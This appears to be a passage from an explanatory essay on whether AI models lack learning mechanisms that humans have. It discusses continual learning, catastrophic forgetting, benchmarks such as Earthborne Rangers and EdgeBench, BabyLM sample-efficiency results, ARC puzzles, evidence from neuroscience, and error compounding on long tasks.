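A new accountant is slow in the first week but useful by the third month, having learned which clients send incomplete receipts, which manager prefers a phone call to an email, and which shortcut in the firm's software loses data. GPT-6 Astra can learn one of ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people need, but its weights don't change as it plays. If most jobs require lasting learning like the accountant's, and only changing weights can provide it, then deep learning lacks a mechanism that every human worker has.

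### Three versions of the argument

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. A delivery driver who could remember only 1,000 of a city's 100,000 streets would benefit a little on every route from memorising the busiest 1,000, but would do much better by continually replacing old streets with those on the current route. Sutton and Javed conclude that agents must keep learning for as long as they act, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

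Sutton proposed a design called OaK, short for options and knowledge, in a July talk reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. The agent picks out features of its situation that matter, sets itself the problem of learning to bring each one about, and uses the resulting skills to plan in large steps. Sutton conceded that nobody can build this yet and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen that month to found Oak Lab with Javed. The lab aims to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses.

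In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful employees less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. Someone who wants a language model to improve at a task can do little except rewrite its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He accepted that models learn within a session, but argued that they lose most of what they learned when it ends and that a written summary is a poor substitute. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, which makes his argument at least as much about how hard the problem is as about whether it requires a new mechanism.

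Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the version of the argument that is most directly about mechanism. He argues that real expertise consists of new concepts built on other new concepts, that a network holds such concepts in its weights, and that a context window is unsuited to building many layers of them. If he is right, a model pretrained on text without any linear algebra could not become fluent in the subject from a textbook in its context window, although a student could in a year.

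Byrnes also doubts that a model can pick up continual learning by imitating people. If a program learns a video game by adjusting its own weights over a million moves, a transformer with fixed weights would have to work out the effect of all those adjustments within its context window to predict how the program will play at the end. In practice, finding out requires running the learning program.

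A 2022 DeepMind experiment is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's second point. Researchers trained a transformer on the learning histories of simple game-playing programs, from first attempts to mastery. With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved by trial and error on new tasks of the same kind. This shows that teaching a model to learn by imitation isn't hopeless, though the tasks were too small to show that imitation could teach a model to learn for months.

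Sutton and Javed's argument has a different gap. If the world is too big to learn in advance, an agent has to keep learning, but it could store what it learns outside its weights, as the delivery driver could by writing in a notebook.

### Why networks forget

Simply leaving training switched on after release would not work well. Consider a single unit like the one in the first section, except that it outputs the weighted sum itself. It learns how formally to write to two clients, where 1 means very formal and −1 very casual. It has three inputs. The first is 1 for every email, the second is 1 only for client A, and the third is 1 only for client B. Gradient descent gives these values:

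| Training so far | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A until correct | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B until correct | −0.25, 0.5, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A and B in alternation | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on B alone changes the first weight, which the unit also uses for A, and erases most of what the unit had learned about A. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. The last row shows that the unit can learn both clients. It forgets A only because the training on B includes no examples of A. Developers prevent this when they train a new model by mixing old examples with new ones. But doing so after every working day is impractical, because it requires storing the old data and paying to train on it again.

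A less familiar problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning new things. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in succession, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy on the current task fell from as much as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network without hidden layers. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, others came to duplicate one another, and the weights grew large.

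Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps gradient descent but also slowly replaces units. The program tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer, based on how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are. Occasionally it resets one of the least useful units, giving it random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset hardly changes the network's output. New units are exempt for a while because they need time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks without getting worse.

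Sutton now says that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital. The photograph experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with those behind today's chatbots.

### Notes instead of new weights

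The main reply to all three arguments is that a model can store experience as text. It can keep recent work in its context window, save lessons in files, and use retrieval software that searches a large archive and adds relevant passages to the context window. A model in the accountant's job might write "Client 14 forgets fuel receipts; ask before the 20th" and read the note each month. Text also has advantages over weights. People can read and correct it, many copies of the model can share it, and adding a line doesn't erase the others.

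Context length is a constraint, though perhaps not the worst one. An employee who reads and hears 50,000 words a day takes in about 12 million words in a working year, or roughly 16 million tokens, enough to fill sixteen context windows of a million tokens each. Most of this material is not worth keeping, so the model's main problem is choosing what to write down and finding it again when it is needed.

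Notes would be inadequate for skills that nobody can put into words. Expert chick sexers can tell male from female chicks at a glance but struggle to explain how. If a model learned such a skill from experience, a fresh copy that read its notes would do worse than the original. But a context window can still hold examples of the skill, such as several hundred labelled photographs. The two approaches would therefore differ most on skills that are hard to describe and also need more examples than the window can hold. They would also differ in speed, because people become faster with practice, whereas a model that relies on notes has to reread them each time.

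In Continual Learning Bench, as Snorkel AI describes it, an agent works through a series of related tasks in fields such as software engineering and data science, and what it learns from earlier tasks should help with later ones. The score separates improvement from initial skill. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, simply leaving earlier work in the context window scored higher on this benchmark than using products designed to give models a memory. The systems named there mostly keep experience as text, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well changing the weights would work.

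### An obscure board game

The most direct evidence on practice comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because few people write about it, it needs little spatial reasoning, and mastering it can take dozens of games. A model plays the first five days of the game's story repeatedly, with up to 21 objectives to complete each time. It can take notes, and it is told that only its last games will count.

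Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had reached. Most of the trouble came from "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and got fewer than eight rounds, and neither improved with practice. The models also experimented too little. Each used a single type of deck in at least half of its practice games, although there were 32 basic types to try.

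Epoch then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it. This complicates the case for continual learning. A model that plays badly with good advice in front of it has trouble applying lessons, not just retaining them, and a better memory would not fix that. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was the first guide.

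The test set-up affected scores about as much as the advice did. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness summarised its history after 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the context window was almost full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. Epoch hired Generality Labs to audit the benchmark, and the auditors concluded that it underestimated what models could learn. They also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch reasonably declined to make the models tidy their notes, because keeping good notes is part of the skill being tested.

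Scores then rose very quickly. According to a summary of the October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. Astra had found that one card let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used this card without exploiting its full power. Epoch has since banned it so that the benchmark measures more than the discovery of a single trick. The ban makes sense, but finding that a card is too strong is also a kind of learning, and the best human player had used the same approach. All 13 people in the human comparison played before the ban, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of newer models.

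A high score doesn't show that a model learned from practice, because it may have played well from the start. To separate the two, Epoch subtracts the score a model gets when it has only two games from the score it gets at the end of ten. In July this difference was zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI had measured a gain of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting, and two to three for other leading models. The newest analysis, by Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. (Opus 5.5's gain came in only one setting, which may be why Ou leaves it out.)

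The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch calculates a person's gain by comparing their last two games with their first two. The first two didn't count towards the score, so people may have tried less hard in them, which would make them seem to have learned more than they did. The models' gains are also uncertain because most models had only five runs.

Still, this is evidence against the view that improvement with practice requires changing weights. The auditors and Epoch agree that models in this benchmark can carry lessons from one game to the next only through summaries and notes. Models learned nothing this way in July but a good deal by the autumn, so the earlier failure came from using the summaries and notes poorly. But ten games take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work, so we can infer little from this result about the accountant's third month.

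### Half a day on one task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) covers more kinds of work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, machine-checked proofs and legal documents, and experts needed an average of 57 hours for each. Agents work for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests as often as they like and submit work to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but these raised it from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

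Across about 38,000 hours of such work, the average best score followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. This is a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. For Claude Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 0.97 come within 0.3 points of all the published averages, from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve.

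ByteDance's researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, where finished parts help unlock their neighbours. If x is the share of the attainable score already unlocked, progress per unit of log time is βx(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little remains. Solving this equation gives the curve above. The explanation assumes that finished and unfinished parts are well mixed, and the researchers accept that the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks.

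The log-sigmoid curve accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in the averages, but many S-shaped curves would fit well, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves that the researchers tried had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for a smooth rise that levels off than for this formula or the explanation behind it.

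A rising best score could also come from luck, because more attempts give more chances of a good one. *EdgeBench* tests this on 17 tasks by comparing 12-hour continuous runs of Opus 4.8 with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned.

A longer context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours, even though both versions could save files. As Patel said, a model evidently loses something useful when it has to reduce its experience to notes and summaries, but a longer window recovers some of it without changing the weights.

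The most quoted finding is that learning speed, defined as the points an agent gains in its first two hours, doubles about every three months. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the leading models' gain grew roughly eightfold. The result comes from just 18 tasks, which the researchers chose because all models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points. The trend can't continue for long on this measure, because no model can gain more than 93 points. The measure also mixes learning with ordinary competence. A better programmer improves a program faster than a worse one, even if both learn equally well from their mistakes.

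The curve also doesn't support the hope that an agent will keep improving for as long as it works. With the values above, another 12 hours would raise Opus 4.8's score by less than two points. According to the paper, the fitted ceiling need not be an absolute limit, but people in a new job usually take longer than half a day to come close to their peak. Each run starts from nothing, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent that has finished one legal document would write the next one better.

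### Changing the weights during use

Several research groups are working on networks whose weights change during use. In late 2025, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues applied test-time training, which had helped with the ARC puzzles, to long texts. Their model attends directly only to recent text. As it reads, it takes small gradient steps to predict the text better, so some of its weights retain some information about older material. An earlier stage of training finds starting weights from which these steps work well.

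With 3 billion weights, this model benefited from longer texts as much as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding one specific detail in a long text. Similarly, a person who has read a long novel may know the plot well but not remember the exact wording of a page. Weights seem better suited to general impressions and text to exact facts, so a system that learns on the job may well benefit from both.

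Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, makes different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Some parts change every few tokens, others only after thousands, and the slowest hardly at all. The fast parts can adapt to the current conversation while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. Hope, a test model with 1.3 billion weights, did somewhat better than comparable transformers at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. Those tests mostly measure how good a language model it is, and provide much less evidence about whether it could learn a job.

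Sparse memory updates deal with forgetting most directly. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a network with a large bank of memory slots, where each token activates only a few. When new facts arrive, the training program finds the slots that these facts activate much more than ordinary text does, and changes only those. In the example of the two clients, this would mean changing the third weight and leaving the shared one alone. After the model learned a set of new facts by ordinary training, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on to the network, and by 11% with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts equally well with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

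These are promising results from small models. Separate facts are also much easier to store than the judgement an accountant acquires, and none of the three experiments tested a model over weeks of connected work. All three methods still use gradient descent, so even if learning a job required one of them, that would support only the weak reading of the mechanism claim. The gains on *Earthborne Rangers* suggest that notes and long contexts have not yet reached their limit, so the weak reading is still unproven for this ability too.

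If weight changes worked, they would have one large advantage over human learning. Patel points out that copies of a model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. But merging the changes is another form of the problem with clients A and B. Each copy would adjust weights that the others also use, and merging those adjustments could erase most of what each copy had learned.

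## What the human brain suggests about missing mechanisms

The human brain is the only system known to have every ability that current methods lack, so both sides of the dispute use it as evidence. Sceptics point out how little language a child hears before it can talk, and infer that the brain learns by some mechanism that networks don't have. Supporters of scaling reply that the human brain looks like an enlarged monkey brain, and infer that its abilities come mostly from its size.

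### A child's words and a model's

The sceptics' argument is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard conversation. That is 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.05 trillion words, about 10,500 times the child's 100 million. If GPT-6 Astra had been trained on the 56 trillion tokens that Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters implies for its estimated computation, it would have had about 420,000 times as many words as the child.

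These ratios exaggerate the difference, because the models also learned organic chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages. In the quanta model of scaling, with its measured exponent, a network trained on 10,500 times as much data learns about 5,000 times as many skills, so the data needed per skill only doubles. This is a rough illustration of why a fair comparison requires a network trained on only as many words as a child encounters.

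BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes this comparison. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and more than half of the original collection was speech. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "The dogs by the gate bark" than to "The dogs by the gate barks".

Networks can learn a lot of grammar from this much text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though still worse than people. In May 2026, the best English score in that year's multilingual track was 80.75%, according to a leaderboard snapshot quoted in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Guessing gives 50%, and the majority vote of human judges agrees with the answer key about 96% of the time.

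Other abilities lag further. All the 2025 entries fell short of human scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. They also didn't learn reliably from examples in the context window. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or at least 19 times a child's total. But the threshold probably depends on the data, since Lake and Baroni's tiny transformer learned invented words from a few examples because its training consisted of that kind of task.

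Many entrants trained their models on simple text first, to copy the order of a child's experience, but this rarely helped much. Changes to the architecture or training task worked better, but progress has been uneven. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text, since no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. Under that limit, versions of the previous year's winner still had the best average score in the 100-million-word track.

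### What else a child takes in

Children learn from sight and touch as well as words. By LeCun's count, a young child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large model has through text. A child who hears "cup" while holding a cup may need far fewer sentences to learn what the word means.

So far, adding pictures hasn't made networks learn language faster. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025, the only such entry scored 19.9, against 31.1 for the better baseline. This is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling things. The organisers also supplied ready-made image features that may have held entrants back, and one team outside the main competition beat the baselines with a network that adjusted, word by word, how much it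 used the picture. A better reason to doubt that sight explains the gap is that blind children learn to talk mostly on a near-normal schedule, though they still have touch and conversation.

BabyLM also tested conversation, in a 2025 track where a larger model could correct or grade what the learner wrote. The winning model, which learned from grades on its stories, averaged 54.4 on language tasks, while the best baseline trained on plain text reached 63.0. But a grade on a story is far less informative than feedback from a parent who can see what the child is looking at, so conversation could still matter.

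### Getting more from the same text

While text was plentiful, developers had little reason to make models learn from less of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a network could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if computing power were unlimited. Those tokens amount to about 150 million words, not far above the total a child encounters.

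The usual approach is to enlarge the network and repeat the text, but beyond some point the network memorises the text and its errors on new text rise. Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the lowest reachable error is 3.75 with the usual approach, 3.43 with strong weight decay and 3.17 with averaging as well. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate assumes an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, but five real networks gave a 3.75-fold saving in text.

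The method also helped when they continued training an existing model on mathematics. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one network trained on 73 billion. Some of that gain came from better settings that the larger run didn't use.

For all three approaches, avoidable error still falls as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent between 0.23 and 0.24. Kim and colleagues improved the constant but not the exponent, so this is not a new mechanism by the scaling-exponent criterion. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold saving is about 18% of a 10,500-fold one, so closing the whole gap would take five or six roughly independent improvements of that size. That may be achievable, since this one used only techniques that are decades old.

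An alternative is to train a network on artificial data before it sees any natural language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this and averaging as competing uses for spare computing power once text runs out. Like evolution, this training shapes the learner before it encounters any language.

### What evolution can pass on

Supporters of scaling often say that evolution did the brain's pretraining, so a newborn resembles a pretrained network more than a randomly initialized one. The size of the genome limits how much pretraining evolution could have done. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome carries about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

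"A critique of pure learning", a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, compares the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, and identifying each one's target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, so genes must instead carry compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks these rules can still produce abilities such as a foal's walking within hours of birth, and suggests that most animal behaviour owes more to them than to clever learning.

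Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, or nearly 190 genomes, so evolution can't have given children anything like the facts and vocabulary that pretraining stores. But a program that defines and trains a simple transformer fits into a few hundred lines, so the genome has room for a better learning rule, a better starting structure or a set of drives. The genome's size therefore rules out the most literal version of the pretraining reply but not the sceptics' mechanism. The brain could also have an ordinary learning rule that many small built-in hints make efficient.

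The reply from evolution is stronger for learning later in life. An adult who picks up a new game already has a lifetime of experience, and so is comparable to a model that has finished pretraining, such as GPT-6 Astra when it beat the human baseline on ARC Prize's games.

### Learning ARC puzzles from scratch

Experiments with the ARC grid puzzles show how much a small built-in hint can help. The project *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network trained on about 1,000 puzzles, plus copies with different colours or orientations. It also trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not on the test answers.

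The score depended heavily on two design choices. The network received three-dimensional coordinates for each cell instead of its place in a single long line, a change that takes a few lines of code, and each puzzle had its own learned label. Without either one, the score fell from 44% to 24%.

| System | Size in weights | Pretraining | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None; trains on one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
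| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | None | 45% | 8% |
| The 67-cent transformer | Small | None | 44% | 7% |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | Small | None | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| 2026 competition entry | 76 million | None | — | 35.69% |
| GPT-6.2 | Undisclosed | Very large | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC Prize reports the figures for CompressARC, the Tiny Recursive Model and GPT-6.2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports those for the simpler recursive model, and Faisal reports the 35.69%. The systems were not all tested on the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

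The Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly revises its internal state before it answers, but this apparent new mechanism adds little to its accuracy, according to an analysis cited in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). A single revision gave about 94% of the final accuracy, testing on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added about 10 points, and removing the puzzle labels dropped the score to zero. The 67-cent model gets nearly the same score without such a loop. The model's creator had expected to need new ideas to get that far and now thinks ordinary transformers can reach 65%.

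CompressARC is the extreme case. It starts afresh on every puzzle and searches for a short description of the few grids it has, using no other data. Gradient descent can evidently find some general rules in very little data, but it needs a lot of training to do so. The two recursive models made 100,000 passes through their training puzzles, and the altered copies in effect trained the network to treat colour and orientation as seldom important. People don't start from nothing either, since they have handled objects for years before they see a puzzle.

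The 76-million-weight entry beat the 24% that won the previous year's competition, so small networks are still improving quickly on the harder set. They remain far behind GPT-6.2, and adding more data is still the easiest known way to close that gap.

### A larger primate brain

Supporters of scaling have their own evidence from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in a sample of the mixture. In a 2009 paper, she reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion expected of a primate brain of its weight. A rodent brain of the same weight would have about 12 billion, because rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons. By her later estimate, a chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person.

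If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with three times the neurons, then language, mathematics and science appeared with a modest increase in size. Larger artificial neural networks might likewise gain abilities that smaller ones show no sign of.

But neuron count can't be the whole explanation. Researchers using another counting method found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex (the outer part of the brain most involved in thought) of the long-finned pilot whale, well above the human figure. People also inherit a culture, and someone who grew up without language or teaching would not do science. Neuron counts leave out how the neurons connect, too.

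A bigger problem is that evolution enlarged a brain that already worked. A chimpanzee learns throughout its life, climbs trees and remembers its rivals. Comparing its brain with ours shows that scaling can add a great deal to a design with those abilities. This supports scaling neural networks only if they already have the important parts of that design.

The uniformity of the cortex suggests that different abilities may not each need their own mechanism. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the same layers and columns of cells recur across most of the cortex, and proposed that every region performs the same basic operation on different input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues later rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they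 were arranged in a less orderly way.

These findings make it less likely that each human ability has its own mechanism. They also fit the success of transformers, which use the same layers for text, images and sound. But the operation shared across the cortex might be nothing like attention or gradient descent, and the cortex isn't perfectly uniform. It also contains only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

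### Human and animal minds

In "Darwin's Mistake" (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed the idea that human and ape minds differ only in degree. They argued that other animals learn relations they can perceive, such as "larger than", but only people reason about abstract roles and relations between relations.

In one of their main examples, an animal sees a card with two identical pictures and has to choose another card with two identical pictures over one with two different ones. Some animals pass when each card has sixteen pictures but struggle when it has two. Penn and colleagues suspected that these animals were judging how varied a card looked and had no concept of sameness. Crows and baboons have since passed versions with two pictures, which weakens the case for a sharp divide.

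Gradual improvement can produce a sharp divide in what minds can do without a new mechanism, just as it can produce a sudden jump in scores on a test that gives no partial credit. Penn and colleagues suggested a special mechanism, in which the brain approximates a symbol system that keeps roles separate from whatever fills them. Yet Holyoak, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote a 2023 study in which GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems. Other researchers found that GPT-3 did much worse when the problems used a scrambled alphabet, but GPT-3 is now an old model, and its successors solve nearly all the ARC puzzles.

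Animals have several of the abilities that networks still lack. Crows can recognise a person years after that person trapped them, and squirrels move through trees better than any robot. If networks are missing a mechanism for lasting memory or movement, it is probably an evolutionarily old one that people share with other animals.

### Drives and separate memory systems

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn almost from scratch, including the cortex, and older parts with largely innate circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The older parts produce hunger, curiosity and the wish for other people's approval. On this view, drives help explain children's sample efficiency because they determine what a child practises, whereas a network in pretraining has no influence over which text it gets next. A baby that likes faces and its own babbling collects useful examples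 without anyone choosing them.

Mineault and colleagues reproduce a classification that puts motivational drives among the functions that AI research has rarely explored. Drives would count as a new training signal, so an ability that required them would support the weak reading of the mechanism claim. Mineault and colleagues also cite studies in which training on brain recordings improved audio and video models on tests of meaning and social understanding. But the large sets of recordings mostly cover vision and language, where AI is already strong, so they can't yet show whether recordings would help with motivation.

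Memory is the clearest case of an ability that depends on a separate system. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests and got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror. A person can therefore lose the ability to remember new events and keep their general intelligence, and a larger cortex would probably not have restored what Molaison lost. A model with fixed weights is somewhat similar, since it can't store new events in its weights, though the recent gains on *Earthborne Rangers* suggest that notes can partly substitute for a hippocampus.

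### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

If neuroscientists proved that the cortex learns by a rule quite unlike gradient descent, engineers would have good reason to copy that rule, since together with the rest of the brain it would be sufficient for every human ability. But the proof would not show that the rule was necessary, because machines can sometimes match a human ability by other means. Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov at chess by a method that no human player could use.

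Some neuroscientists think the brain approximates gradient descent. If they are right, sceptics lose their best candidate for a different learning rule, but the brain could still owe its efficiency to its drives, its separate memory systems or its starting structure.

The brain's use of a mechanism shows that the mechanism is necessary only if no other practical method can produce the same ability. The brain's sample efficiency supports that premise only where data are scarce. Developers could make up for a model's slow learning of English by training it on a trillion words, but nobody can collect a trillion words about one firm's clients. When data are that limited, a model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, and the argument for a missing mechanism depends on how often that isn't enough.

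## Long tasks and tasks without a clear check

Closing a company's books for the year may require no new kind of thinking beyond what it takes to enter a single receipt, but it takes much longer, and a mistake in March can spoil the result in December. Choosing an advertising campaign may be quick, but nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good. If models lack the remaining abilities only because the tasks are long or hard to check, the difficulty claim is true of those abilities and the mechanism claim is false.

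### Success over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Single-step accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model can do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

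Yann LeCun has used this formula to argue against language models. They write one token at a time, so if each token has some chance of leading outside the set of acceptable answers, long answers almost always go wrong. LeCun concludes that machines should plan with a world model instead. But by this formula, a model could get half its 50,000-token chains of thought right only if fewer than one token in 72,000 caused an error it couldn't recover from. Models now solve hard mathematics problems with very long chains of thought, so either their error rate is tiny or they recover from most errors. The formula also applies to planners with world models and to people doing long tasks, so it isn't specific to language models.

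Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson from the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Progress that seems to be slowing on short tests may still be speeding up when measured by task length. To test execution alone, they gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then in each turn named words whose numbers the model had to add to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

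### Error correction

The formula changes a great deal if the model can catch its mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share c of them, it succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the 50% point is again 693 steps, because catching nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

A harness can also attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If mistakes are independent and wrong attempts agree with each other, a 1% error rate per attempt becomes about 0.03% per step. The task length at which the harness succeeds half the time then rises to roughly 2,300 steps, with three times as many attempts per step. But a model's attempts are seldom independent. If it misunderstands an instruction once, it will probably misunderstand it again, making the majority answer wrong.

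### Half-lives

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same constant-risk model as Mineault and colleagues. In this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how many minutes a human expert would need. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the half-life, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

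The measured curve is flatter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. If half of all tasks carried a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 90% risk, an agent would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The risk would seem to drop sharply after the first hour, although it is constant within every task.

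METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If the risk of failure per hour is constant, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for a single success, even if some tasks are much riskier than others. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3, so either the risk rises during a task or longer tasks are riskier per hour from the start.

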